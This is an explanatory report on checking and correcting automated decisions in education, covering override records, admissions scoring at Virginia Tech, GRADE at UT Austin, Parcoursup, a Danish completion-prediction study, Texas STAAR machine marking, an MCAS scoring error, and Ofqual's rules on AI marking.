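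Even a little extra work can discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. A form that requires a paragraph to override a recommendation but only one click to accept it has the same bias.

There are several ways to record reasons:

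- **Overrides only.** This takes the least time and reveals recurring faults, but makes accepting the easier choice.
- **Every decision.** This treats both choices equally. At one minute each, 200 files take just over 3 hours, though many of the reasons may be no more than "agree".
- **Overrides and a random sample of acceptances.** This saves time if the system chooses the sample after the tutor has decided. If tutors know beforehand which acceptances will need a reason, they may treat those files differently.

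For the foundation files, the college can realistically record every decision. Each record should state which document the tutor checked and what it showed, because "certificate says 7, software used 5" is more useful than "professional judgement". If five tutors record the same discrepancy in one morning, the head of maths has grounds to stop the software. Records can also show whether tutors override the software more readily for some groups than for others. Green cites studies in which American judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. The manual step in DUO's grant checks also proved discriminatory.

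Managers should be careful about using these records to judge staff. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied less on AI advice when others could see how much they used it. A tutor who expects criticism for agreeing too often may overturn correct recommendations to look independent, and one with a target for files per hour may accept wrong ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding not harm the careers of staff who work to a speed target. A manager could leave time spent on overrides out of any hourly figure and discuss a tutor's override rate only while looking at the files themselves.

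### What the break-even formula leaves out

The formula treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose, in the original example, each of the 30 errors that reviewers remove would have deprived a student of a place, while each of the 45 they add causes a delay of a few weeks. If the college considers a lost place twice as harmful as a delay, the reviewers prevent 60 units of harm and cause 45, so the review is worthwhile despite the extra errors. If a removed error is *h* times as harmful as an added one, the condition becomes *h* × *c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*). The college should choose *h* before it sees the results, because a large enough value chosen afterwards can justify almost any review.

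The formula also assumes that overturning a wrong output produces a right one. This holds when there are only two classes, but a reviewer who changes an essay mark from 48 to 55 when it should be 65 has removed only part of the error. The formula also counts cases one at a time, so it gives no extra credit to a reviewer who traces one error to 39 other applications, as Marta's reviewer did.

Finally, students may value being heard by a person even when the person is no more accurate than the software. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that discussions of human oversight focus too much on the person operating the system. It examines whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and reshape it. Green is sceptical about overrides but accepts that some decisions need human judgement because they involve ethics and individual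 circumstances. A student who missed most of a school year through illness may reasonably want to explain this to a person instead of having a program treat her grades like everyone else's.

A college can provide this without reviewing all 1,000 placements. If 60 students ask for a 20-minute conversation with a tutor who has their schoolwork and can change their class, the conversations will take 20 hours in total. Tutors will make some mistakes too, but they will hear things that are not in the file.

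## Checking scores and rankings in admissions

Correcting one applicant's score in admissions may take a place away from another applicant, whereas a tutor can usually move a student to another maths class without taking anybody's seat. Admissions offices also receive more files than staff can read closely, so they must decide how much of each file a person will see.

Universities combine people and software in different ways, and each arrangement lets different errors through. At Virginia Tech, a person scores each essay and an AI model confirms the score. At the University of Texas at Austin, software scored applicants for a doctoral programme, and staff read some files in full and others briefly. For many courses in France, software produces a provisional ranking of applicants that a committee may change.

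### A human score that an AI model confirms

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. One person and an AI each score every essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads an essay only if the two scores differ by more than two points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*, admissions staff alone make the final decision on each application.

When two people scored each essay, a third read it only if their scores were more than four points apart. Virginia Tech presented the new, lower limit of two points as a way to ensure accuracy. But the new limit applies to the gap between a person and a model, so it is not necessarily stricter. For example, a model that gave every essay a 7 would be within two points of every human score from 5 to 9.

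In these invented examples, a panel of careful readers would give each essay a 9:

| Human | AI | Gap | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | No second reader, and none needed |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | A second reader can correct the human's mistake |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | A second reader checks a score that was already right |
| 7 | 9 | 2 | No second reader, so the human's smaller mistake remains |
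| 5 | 6 | 1 | No second reader, though both scores are far too low |

Under the old rule, two readers could have given an essay 5 and 9 without triggering a third reading. The new rule is better at catching an error that only the human makes. It cannot catch the error in the last row because only disagreement triggers it.

### Errors that the reader and the model share

A university can easily mistake shared errors for reliability. Suppose that in 1,000 essays the human makes 100 serious errors and the model also makes 100. If the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 of the same essays. Only one of them is wrong on another 180 essays, and the large gap between the scores sends these to a second reader, so the rule misses 10 of the human's errors. Now suppose the model makes the same mistake as the human on 50 essays. Only 100 essays go to a second reader, and the rule misses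 50 of the human's errors, even though agreement has risen from 82% to 90%.

At Virginia Tech, the model and the human readers could make the same errors because, as Gecker reported, the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If earlier readers undervalued a certain style of writing, the model may have learned to do the same.

A small bias in the model can also weaken the check for one group. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that scores from large language models differed subtly from human scores for students still learning English. Suppose a model scores these students' essays one point too low, and a human gives a 6 to an essay that deserves a 9. An unbiased model would give it a 9, and the three-point gap would bring in a second reader. Because the biased model gives it an 8, the gap is only two points,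 and the 6 stands without a second reading.

Virginia Tech wrote its announcement and FAQs before the first cycle, so they contain no results from it. The university said that researchers had tested the model for accuracy and fairness, and promised that the research group would monitor it closely. To judge the first cycle, an outsider would need to know how many essays went to a second reader, how often that reader supported the model's score over the first reader's, and how both figures varied between groups of applicants.

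The share of essays sent to a second reader also affects the time saved. Gecker reported 57,622 applications in the previous cycle and an average reading time of two minutes per essay. Replacing one reading of each of the roughly 230,000 essays would save about 7,700 hours, close to the university's own figure of at least 8,000. If a tenth of the essays needed a second reader, those readings would use about 770 of the hours saved.

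To look for shared errors, the university has to reread essays on which the human and the model agreed. Experienced staff could score a random sample of 500 of these essays in about 17 hours, without seeing the earlier scores. If they found 25 serious errors, the best estimate for 200,000 essays that had passed without a second reader would be 10,000 errors, with a plausible range of about 7,000 to 15,000. Comparing English learners with other applicants would require a separate sample from each group.

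### How GRADE decided which files to read closely

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE from 2013 to 2020. According to Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), the department had assigned at least two reviewers to each doctoral application when about 200 people applied each year. Doing the same for almost three times as many applicants would have taken about 700 hours of faculty time.

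GRADE learned from 1,467 applications and the committee's decisions on them between 2009 and 2012. For each new applicant, it estimated the probability that the committee would say yes and converted this into a score of up to 5. In 2013, the score determined how closely staff read the file:

| GRADE score | Applications | What the reviewer had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Check the score quickly |
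| Above 3.83, up to 4.4 | 148 | Review the file in full |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Check the score quickly |

A full review took about 20 minutes and a quick check about four. In a quick check, reviewers looked for information the model did not have, such as publications and awards. The model also did not use applicants' statements of purpose, because they had not improved its predictions. The published list of things to check does not mention these statements either, so an applicant who used one to explain a bad year depended on a reviewer choosing to read it.

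A reviewer who agreed with GRADE did not have to enter a score, but one who disagreed had to do a full review, which took five times as long. This discouraged disagreement. Even so, about 78 of the 440 files in the top and bottom groups received a full review, either because a reviewer disagreed or because the file turned out to be near the final cut-off.

The department needed 0.62 full reviews per applicant in 2013, down about 70% from 2.06 in 2011. Waters and Miikkulainen estimated that total reviewing time fell by 74%, from 549 hours to 145. Their estimate leaves out 150 extra reviews by committee members who did not follow the instructions. At 20 minutes each, these reviews would have added 50 hours, making the fall about 64%.

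### What GRADE learned from past decisions

GRADE could use an applicant's previous college as evidence. If *n* people from a college had applied before and the committee had admitted *m* of them, GRADE's estimate of that college's admission rate was

(*α* + *m*) / (*α* + *β* + *n*)

where *α* and *β* set the starting estimate for a college with little or no record. Suppose *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 1.8. A college with no past applicants gets 10%. One with 10 past applicants, all unsuccessful, gets 1.7%, and one with 12 successes among 40 gets 29%. GRADE converted such estimates into odds and gave them considerable weight. Like the pupils whose grades Ofqual's model limited to their school's past results, a strong applicant could start behind because of people who had applied years earlier.

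When Waters and Miikkulainen gave the GRADE model applicants' gender, ethnicity and national origin, it assigned those features no weight. They concluded that the department's decisions rested on academic merit. The finding does not establish this, because their method tends to drop a feature when others carry the same information. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that GRADE might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and one researcher was surprised that the department had apparently not compared scores across demographic groups.

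GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, but predicting "reject" for everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. Committee members had seen GRADE's scores before they decided, so some may have agreed with the model because of the score. A 2012 trial was a better test because committee members had not seen the scores, but the published accuracy figures are from 2013.

GRADE was best at identifying weak applications. It could pick out about half of the 496 rejected applicants, or about 250 people, with almost no mistakes. But the department gave quick checks to 413 low-scoring files, and about 165 of those were in a range where the model was less reliable. Fully reviewing these 165 would have taken up to 44 more hours, a small part of the time saved.

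The department and the university gave different reasons for ending GRADE. The department mentioned the risk of encoding bias in a statement of 1 December 2020, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that the system had become too difficult to maintain.

### When software decides which files go unread

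With a quick check, a person at least sees the file, but in some ranking designs people read only the top of the list. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, simulated this by putting the 1,509 applicants with the highest predicted chance of admission into a "top pool". Their model was trained on past decisions at one institution, and the training data counted waitlisted and withdrawn applicants as denied. Some who withdrew may have been excellent applicants with a better offer elsewhere, so a model trained this way may underrate similar applicants.

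CRANE (2026), a British cyber security research network, told funding applicants that it might use AI in initial assessment but that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. AI then rejected half the proposals before people saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE agreed to reassess every application after a backlash.

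A safer design uses the ranking to speed up acceptances. Higher Ed Dive described a Student Select product that sorts applicants into three tiers by likelihood of admission. Staff can approve the top tier more quickly but still review everyone else. A hasty acceptance does not harm the applicant who receives it, though it may take a place that another applicant deserved.

### A provisional order that a committee may change

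France runs most admissions to first-year higher education through a national platform, Parcoursup. When a course has more applicants than places, a committee of teaching staff, not the platform, ranks the applicants. Many committees start with a local ranking tool, in which they choose which marks and other information to count and how much weight to give each. The tool calculates a provisional ranking, which the committee can change after looking at applicants' files.

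The choice of weights may matter more than any later correction. Suppose one applicant has 16 out of 20 in maths and 10 in French, while another has 12 and 16. If maths counts for 60% and French for 40%, both get 13.6. If the committee raises maths to 70%, the first gets 14.2 and the second 13.2. On a course with 3,000 applicants, a one-point gap could separate them by hundreds of places in the ranking.

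The committee is unlikely to undo such effects by hand. Reading the 300 files nearest the cut-off at 10 minutes each takes 50 hours. This review may help an applicant who just missed a place, but not one ranked 2,000th whose school marks unusually strictly. To find that kind of error, the committee would have to compare schools' marking before setting the weights, or read a random sample from the whole list.

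French law protects the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. A students' union challenged this, and on 3 April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the law on one condition. After each admissions round, every institution must publish the criteria it used and state how far it used algorithms to examine applications. It does not have to publish the algorithm itself. This information can help next year's applicants, but it comes too late for students in the completed round to correct anything.

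Disclosure has not settled the dispute. Times Higher Education's *Why French students want 'opaque' admissions platform scrapped* (October 2026) reported experts' warnings that Parcoursup lacks transparency and has done little to help disadvantaged students compete. One pupil at a demonstration carried a placard reading "Parcoursup our future is not an algorithm". Abolishing the national platform would not by itself remove the local tools, because courses would still have more applicants than places and committees would still want a quick way to rank applicants.

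### Accuracy and oversight in the Danish study

The Texas and French tools reproduce judgements that committees have made or would make. A model can instead predict which students will finish their degree. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with national records from Denmark. Each programme there fills some places by school grade average and can fill others by having staff assess applicants who ask for it.

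The researchers trained models on students from 2006 to 2016 and tested them on those from 2017. The main models used school grades and the programme the student entered. The researchers compared rankings by how often a randomly chosen student who finished ranked above a randomly chosen student who did not. Guessing would give 50%. Grade averages, adjusted for the programme, gave 64.6%. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted grades and related information, gave 68.5%. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, gave 69.6%.

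Danish universities were about to cut their intake by about 10%, so Nielsen and colleagues simulated removing the lowest-ranked tenth of students from each programme, 4,025 people in all.

| Ranking | Removed students who in fact finished | Share of those removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing grade or staff ranking | 2,281 | 56.7% |
| Logistic regression | 1,904 | 47.3% |
| Transformer | 1,768 | 43.9% |

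Even the simple model would have prevented the rejection of 377 future graduates, and nearly three-quarters of the transformer's advantage came from switching to any model. A university that needs to explain its decisions can therefore choose the simpler model with a modest loss of accuracy. But using either model would still have meant rejecting more than 1,700 people who went on to graduate. A better ranking reduces mistaken rejections but doesn't show which rejections are mistaken.

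The models also ranked students better than staff did, although staff had essays, CVs and sometimes tests that the models lacked. Among the 555 lowest-ranked students who had entered through staff assessment, 64.5% finished, compared with 58% of the 555 whom logistic regression ranked lowest. This comparison is somewhat unfair to staff because everyone in the data had already won a place, so staff got no credit for the applicants they had rejected. Staff may also have been looking for qualities other than the likelihood of finishing.

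The models ranked students about as evenly across groups as the existing system did, but their error rates still differed by sex, immigrant background and family circumstances. These differences mostly disadvantaged groups that have historically done worse, except in the case of sex, where the models were biased against men.

Despite its title, the study estimated the cost of human oversight from assumptions rather than measuring it. Nielsen and colleagues assumed that staff would override 18% of the model's decisions, a figure from American judges' bail decisions, and that each override would reduce accuracy to that of the existing ranking. Multiplying 377 graduates by 18% and by about $230,000 in tax revenue per graduate gives a cost of $15.6 million a year. The researchers call this estimate very uncertain. A reviewer who overrode the model only after finding a missing grade would probably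 improve the result.

### Consistency, speed and individual judgement

Supporters of these tools have a good case against relying on people alone. Virginia Tech's head of enrolment told Gecker that an AI model does not get tired or have a bad day. A researcher made a similar point to Higher Ed Dive, adding that there is little good data on how well admissions staff do without algorithms. Faster decisions also help applicants. Virginia Tech expected to send decisions in late January, a month earlier than usual, which would give students more time to compare offers.

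But consistency is valuable only if the scores are right. A tired reader marks some essays too high and others too low, and a second reader will often notice. If a model takes a point off every applicant from a certain kind of school, it repeats the error thousands of times, and the error is harder to spot because each score looks normal on its own. A computer scientist quoted in Higher Ed Dive added that a university never learns how the people it rejected would have done. The Danish researchers avoided this problem only by simulating a smaller intake among students who had been admitted, so they could not test their models on people who had never been admitted.

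Individual judgement is most useful when a file contains something that a general rule ignores. According to Gecker, Stony Brook University in New York is testing AI summaries that could alert staff to an illness or a death in the family. At the California Institute of Technology, a chatbot interviews applicants about their research projects on video, and faculty members review the recordings. Staff who use summaries still need to read some of the original essays, because they cannot tell from a summary what it has left out.

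Most universities can best use a ranking to decide the order in which staff read files. A university can also use it to accept applicants at the top quickly. It should be more reluctant to use the ranking for quick rejections, and should limit them to scores at which blind full reviews have found almost no mistakes.

### How a rejected applicant can get a check

An applicant's chance of a further check depends more on the institution's procedures than on the type of software.

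| System | What an applicant can do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia Tech | Ask the admissions office; the FAQs describe no appeal of an essay score | The applicant may not know that a score was wrong |
| GRADE | Ask the department; Waters and Miikkulainen describe no appeal | Few people outside the department knew GRADE existed |
| Parcoursup | Ask the institution for the criteria and the reasons for its decision, then challenge the decision in court | An explanation is not a new ranking, and the place may be gone |
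| Danish admissions | Request a staff assessment when applying | The applicant has to ask before knowing the result |

In Denmark's current system, staff assessment produces a separate ranking, so applicants who do badly in the assessment keep the same chance of a place based on grades. Other countries could copy this advantage, but nobody has tested the system alongside the algorithms in the study.

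A review after the decision need not take long. If Virginia Tech rejected 40,000 people and 2% asked for a new reading of their essays, reading four essays for each of these 800 applicants would take about 107 hours, while the AI model saves thousands of hours. The new reader should not see the earlier scores, but the university should tell applicants their scores so that they can decide whether to ask for a review.

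Giving an applicant a place after a correction is difficult because, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, overriding one prediction can change the rankings of others. Suppose a correction moves Anna into the last place on an economics course. Bo loses that place and falls back on his second choice, law, where he ranks above Clara. Clara then loses her place, and she may already have signed a lease.

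Universities can avoid this by letting applicants check their data before offers go out. For errors that emerge later, a course with 200 places could hold back three until the deadline for reviews. If nobody wins a review, the places go to the next three people on the list, who will have waited a few weeks longer. If four people win reviews, the university will have to find an extra place or offer the fourth a guaranteed start the following year.

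## Checking and correcting machine-marked work

Correcting a mark is usually easier than correcting an admissions ranking. Raising one student's mark rarely disadvantages another student, and the best evidence for checking it, the student's own work, is already on file. But two good markers often give the same essay different marks, so an exam body has to decide how far a machine's mark may differ from a person's before it counts as wrong.

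### Measuring agreement

To test marking software, an exam body has several people mark the same sample of answers without seeing one another's marks or the software's. Their agreement with each other is the standard for the software. Suppose a person and a program each score 100 essays from 0 to 3:

| Person's score | Software: 0 | Software: 1 | Software: 2 | Software: 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
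| 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

A person and the software give the same score to 70 of 100 essays, so exact agreement is 70%. Another 28 essays get adjacent scores, meaning one point apart. The person gives each of the last two essays a 3, and the software gives each a 0.

Quadratic weighted kappa squares the gap between two scores, so large gaps count more. The 28 one-point gaps add 28 and the two three-point gaps add 18, for a total of 46. If the software had assigned the same scores at random, the expected total would be 210. Kappa is therefore 1 − 46/210, or 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

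*Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a Texas Education Agency technical report on the state's school tests, gives typical limits. For short answers, the software's rate of exact agreement with people may be at most 5.25 percentage points lower than the rate between two people, and its kappa at most 0.10 lower. Its average score may differ from theirs by at most 0.15 standard deviations. If two people agreed on 72% of the essays in the table, with a kappa of 0.80, the software would meet all three limits even though it gave no marks to two students who wrote excellent essays.

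*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, concludes that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that a mark is valid. For example, software might match people's scores by rewarding length, then fail once students learn to pad their answers. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) therefore compares the reasons that models and people give as well as their scores.

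### Errors that an average hides

Suppose software marks 1,000 essays, 100 of them in an informal style. It matches the human score on 765 of the 900 formal essays (85%) but on only 55 of the informal ones, so overall agreement is 82%. If two human markers agree on 80% of the essays, the software looks better than a second marker, even though it mis-scores 45 of the 100 informal essays. If 40 of those 45 scores are one point too low and the other errors cancel out, the average score across all 1,000 essays falls by only 0.04 points.

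This kind of error is a risk with large language models. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that writing style strongly affected two models' marks on essays but had little effect in maths and programming. The maths result is less reassuring than it seems, because both models gave nearly full marks to most maths answers, which left little room for style to make a difference. Their maths marks also had almost no correlation with human ones.

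An exam body has to check the informal essays separately, like the small groups in an impact assessment. Reading all 100 at 10 minutes each would take under 17 hours.

### Which answers people read in Texas

The Texas state tests, known as STAAR, include short answers and essays. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the scoring engine was trained on 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024) explains that this is roughly the number for each question. According to the Texas Education Agency, the contractor retrained the engine after the spring 2024 tests on between 2,515 and 23,129 of that year's answers per question, and rescored everything.

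The agency adopted the engine partly to save money. The Texas Tribune reported that the number of temporary scorers fell from about 6,000 in 2023 to under 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle reported a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000, with net savings of about $9.8 million. The counts conflict, but both imply a cut of about two-thirds.

The spring 2024 reading and writing tests produced 9.69 million answers, and the agency sent 28.2% of them to people:

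| Reason for sending the answer to a person | Short answers | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual wording or scores | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The human scorers did not see the engine's score, and their own score replaced it. "Low confidence" means that, according to a statistical model, the engine's score was unlikely to match a person's. The agency found that the engine did perform poorly on these answers, so this route sends people many of the hardest cases.

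Human review of low-confidence answers cannot catch a mistake that the engine makes with high confidence. A random check can, but only in the answers it includes. If a fault caused the engine to mis-score 1,000 essays, human scorers checking a random 10% would correct about 100 of them, and the rest would stay wrong unless somebody noticed the pattern.

Some answers never reach a person. The engine gives zero to essays that have eight words or fewer, are written mainly in Spanish, or mostly copy the passage or the question. The random check excludes these essays, along with blank ones and refusals. Together they made up about 10% of all essays in spring 2024, or some 320,000, and nearly 16% in the third grade.

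Most of these zeros are probably right, since eight words are hardly enough for an essay. The rule on copying is riskier, because a child who quotes at length and then makes a good point could get a zero. Reading a random 400 of the zeros at two minutes each would take about 13 hours. Even if all 400 were right, as many as 2,400 of the 320,000 zeros could plausibly be wrong, but the agency would at least have tested the rule.

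### How well the Texas engine did

On short answers in the random sample, two people gave the same score 84.8% of the time, and the engine matched the final human score 87.1% of the time. This comparison favours the engine because the final scores were set after an expert had settled disagreements between the human scorers, and because the sample included answers the contractor had used to train the engine.

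For one tenth-grade question, whether the engine met the agreement criterion depended on the sample used. Two people agreed on 84.1% of answers. The engine agreed with the final score on 79.5% of the full random sample, which is within the limit, but on only 77.0% of the answers kept out of training, which is outside it. In its summary, the agency relies on the full sample and concludes that every question met the criteria.

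For essays, the combined scores had to meet a minimum kappa of 0.70 and the limit on average scores, but there was no limit for exact agreement. For the ideas in tenth-grade essays, scored from 0 to 6, kappa was 0.87, but the engine matched the human score on only half the essays and was at least two points away on 12%. Not all of these differences were the engine's mistakes, since two people scoring the same essays on the underlying scale of 0 to 3 agreed on only 60%.

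### What a rescore can establish

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* lists rescoring as the last step. To help districts answer questions about the new method, the agency had offered them more information about certain students' essays from December 2023 in an earlier notice. This information matters because a school that sees only a total score cannot tell which essays to query.

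Districts and officials can easily misread rescoring results. Suppose a district asks for 500 rescores and 200 scores go up. The district cannot conclude that 40% of all its scores were too low, because it chose essays whose scores looked wrong. The state also cannot conclude that the remaining scores are fine, because nobody reread those essays.

Some of the 200 scores would have gone up even if a person had marked the essays first, because markers differ. The district could estimate how many by mixing in 100 essays whose scores it had no reason to doubt. If 15 of those went up, ordinary disagreement would account for about 75 of the 200 increases, and the other 125 would need a different explanation.

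Rescoring on request also favours students whose schools have the staff and money to ask. It is a useful last resort, but random checks have to come first because they cover schools that never ask.

### The 2025 error in Massachusetts

In summer 2025, a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in MCAS, the Massachusetts state tests, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state said this affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That average does not match the total, which works out to almost ten essays per district.

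A third-grade teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some preliminary scores looked wrong. ClassCloud, an education newsletter, stresses that neither the contractor, Cognia, nor the state found the error. Assistant superintendent Wendy Crocker-Roberge then reread essays. Boston.com reported that two scores seemed to be off by one and two points, and that a third essay had received 0 out of 7 but deserved 6. Cognia investigated, rescored the affected essays, re-examined random batches and resolved the problem in early August.

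The correction worked because Massachusetts gives districts preliminary results and a set period to question them. The teacher also knew how her pupils usually wrote, which the contractor's scorers could not have known.

A random check would probably have missed the fault. Only about 1 essay in 540 was scored wrongly, so a sample of 500 would have had a 39% chance of containing none of them. One or two bad scores would have looked like ordinary disagreement. Checking implausible scores would have worked better for the worst case. For example, a person could read every essay of more than 100 words that gets zero, though this would still have missed the two smaller errors.

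Machine scoring has continued to spread since then. ClassCloud reports that New Jersey's contractor for its new 2026 tests expected to have people score about 25% of answers. The year before, machines alone had scored about 90% of essays in the state's tests.

### Language models as markers

The Texas engine needs thousands of scored answers for each question, but a language model can mark an essay without any, so a single lecturer can now use one. Williamson points out, however, that such a model may give the same answer different marks on different occasions, and that its stated confidence may not reflect its accuracy. A rule that sends answers to human markers when the model's confidence is low therefore needs testing for each model and task.

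*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* tested how an AI agent marked handwritten university exams. The 2026 study found a correlation of 0.97 between the agent's total marks and a person's. Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so it would not change if the agent took 10 marks off every student. The average difference was about two-thirds of a mark. For most exams, the agent's total was between two marks below the person's and just under one mark above.

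That is a small difference for most students but not for those close to a grade boundary. Suppose 200 students sit an exam with a pass mark of 40. If a person would give six of them exactly 40 and the agent gives them 39, all six fail. To guard against this, the trial required a person to review every grade before it became official. A department without time for that could have a person mark only the papers within three marks of a boundary. At 15 minutes each, 25 such papers would take about 6 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 200.

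Other research found the opposite error, with AI marking higher than humans. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reported on a study whose researchers advise against relying on language models to mark extended writing. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites a study of psychology essays in which AI was more lenient than the instructors and its marks did not agree with theirs. It also cites extensive evidence that teachers mark with racial and gender bias. A department cannot use a correction from another study, because the size and direction of the error depend on the model and the task.

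*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that earlier marking in the same session biases a model's next mark, and it recommends a separate session for each piece of work. If a lecturer pastes 80 essays into one chat, each student's mark may depend partly on the essays marked earlier. To check, the lecturer can resubmit 20 of the essays in a different order and compare the marks.

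### Teachers who see a proposed mark

Many schools would have a teacher approve each machine mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested how well this works in a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, described in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. They showed the teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong grade, and told some that an AI system had given the grade and others that another teacher had.

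Teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade from the AI than from a colleague. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger when the grade was labelled as the AI's. If that gap is the distance between the teacher's final grade and the fair one, the effect is modest. For example, a teacher who would leave a student 5 points short after a colleague's harsh grade would leave the student about 6 points short after the AI's.

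The comparison is between two labels, so it does not show how far either grade moved teachers from the one they would have given unaided. That effect could be much larger than the difference between the labels. A registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, could measure it, because teachers grade short examples of student work with no suggestion, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade and a one-sentence reason. Another registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, also varies the student's name to test whether AI reduces or magnifies bias between groups.

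A school can estimate the pull for itself. Suppose a department has AI draft marks for 300 essays, and randomly chooses 50 for teachers to mark without seeing the draft. Across those 50, the teachers' marks average 5 points above the hidden drafts. Across the other 250, where teachers edit the draft, their marks average only 2 points above it. The teachers who saw the draft made 2 of the 5 points of correction that it needed, so the draft pulled them 60% of the way towards its own mark:

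pull = 1 − (average change when editing) / (average difference when marking blind)

The formula works only if the draft marks are too high or too low on average. If half are 5 points too high and half are 5 points too low, the differences cancel out, and the department has to analyse the two groups separately.

### Marking blind or editing a draft

Editing a machine's draft may save time. If marking an essay takes 12 minutes and editing a draft takes 6, the department would spend 60 hours marking all 300 essays blind, or 30 hours editing drafts for all of them. Marking 50 blind and editing drafts for the other 250 would take 35 hours, so measuring how much the drafts influence teachers would add 5 hours. However, a teacher who reads the essay properly before looking at the draft may save very little time.

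Blind marking, in which the marker does not see the software's draft mark, is justified when the mark counts towards a qualification and depends on judgement, as in a final-year essay. An error in the draft mark is hard to notice in such work, and the student may have no later chance to make up lost marks. Blind marking is also right for any sample used to measure the software's accuracy.

Editing a machine's draft marking is reasonable for practice work, where the student mainly needs quick comments and a slightly wrong mark does little harm. It can also suit answers that a teacher can check quickly, such as a numerical result with clear working.

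Telling students that AI wrote the first draft may make errors easier to find. A teacher who edits AI drafts wrote in EdSurge that students readily say the AI got something wrong, but would not tell him that he had. This is one teacher's experience, but the practice is easy to try.

### Ofqual's rules on AI marking

In September 2023, Ofqual told exam boards in England that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules, partly because the rules require human judgement and partly because of the risk of bias, inaccuracy and opaque marks (Ofqual, 2024). The ban does not cover computer marking in which experts have set every rule in advance.

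Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews marking. AI therefore cannot be the only marker of a learner's work or the only reviewer of a disputed mark. Gateway, an awarding organisation, applies this rule to its own marking and to work that colleges mark themselves.

Ofqual reconsidered the evidence in 2026 and kept the rule. In January, its *Using AI in marking* (2026) described AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, but promising for training markers and checking their work. On 16 July, Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy paper with a version that puts more emphasis on efficiency and growth, but the regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

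Texas's method would probably break the English rule, because the engine alone scores about 72% of answers. An English board could instead have an examiner mark every script and use AI to flag marks that seem wrong, much as Virginia Tech uses a model to confirm human essay scores. If the examiner gives 12 and the AI predicts 18, a senior examiner reads the script. A false alarm would then take a few minutes to check and wouldn't change the student's grade, provided the senior examiner marks the script before seeing either figure.

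This arrangement saves little of the cost of marking, and some in the industry want Ofqual to move faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that AI should be compared with fallible human markers, not with perfection. It describes a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers and sent less certain ones to people. The result is promising, but at that rate the AI's marks could differ from the benchmark on up to 1,800 of every 20,000 answers. The project's value depends on how many of those answers were sent to people.

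AI marking also complicates appeals. Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reported his warning that the present right to a second human review would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker. An examiner can explain which sentence lost the mark, but a language model's explanation may not be the real reason for its score. Having an examiner re-mark the work avoids that problem, because they can give their own reasons.

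### Settling a disputed mark

An institution that uses machine marks could handle a dispute like this:

1. A member of staff checks for mechanical faults, such as a missing page, another student's file or an answer scored against the wrong question.
2. A qualified marker who had no part in the first mark re-marks the work. This person sees the work, the mark scheme and some agreed examples, but not the first mark, the software's comments or the mark the student hopes for.
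3. If only software had marked the work before, the new mark replaces the old one, because no person had yet judged it.
4. If a person had marked the work or approved the machine's mark, the institution compares the two. When they differ by more than two trained markers normally would, a senior marker reads the work, then looks at both marks and the reasons for them, and decides.
5. The student receives the mark with reasons that refer to the work itself.

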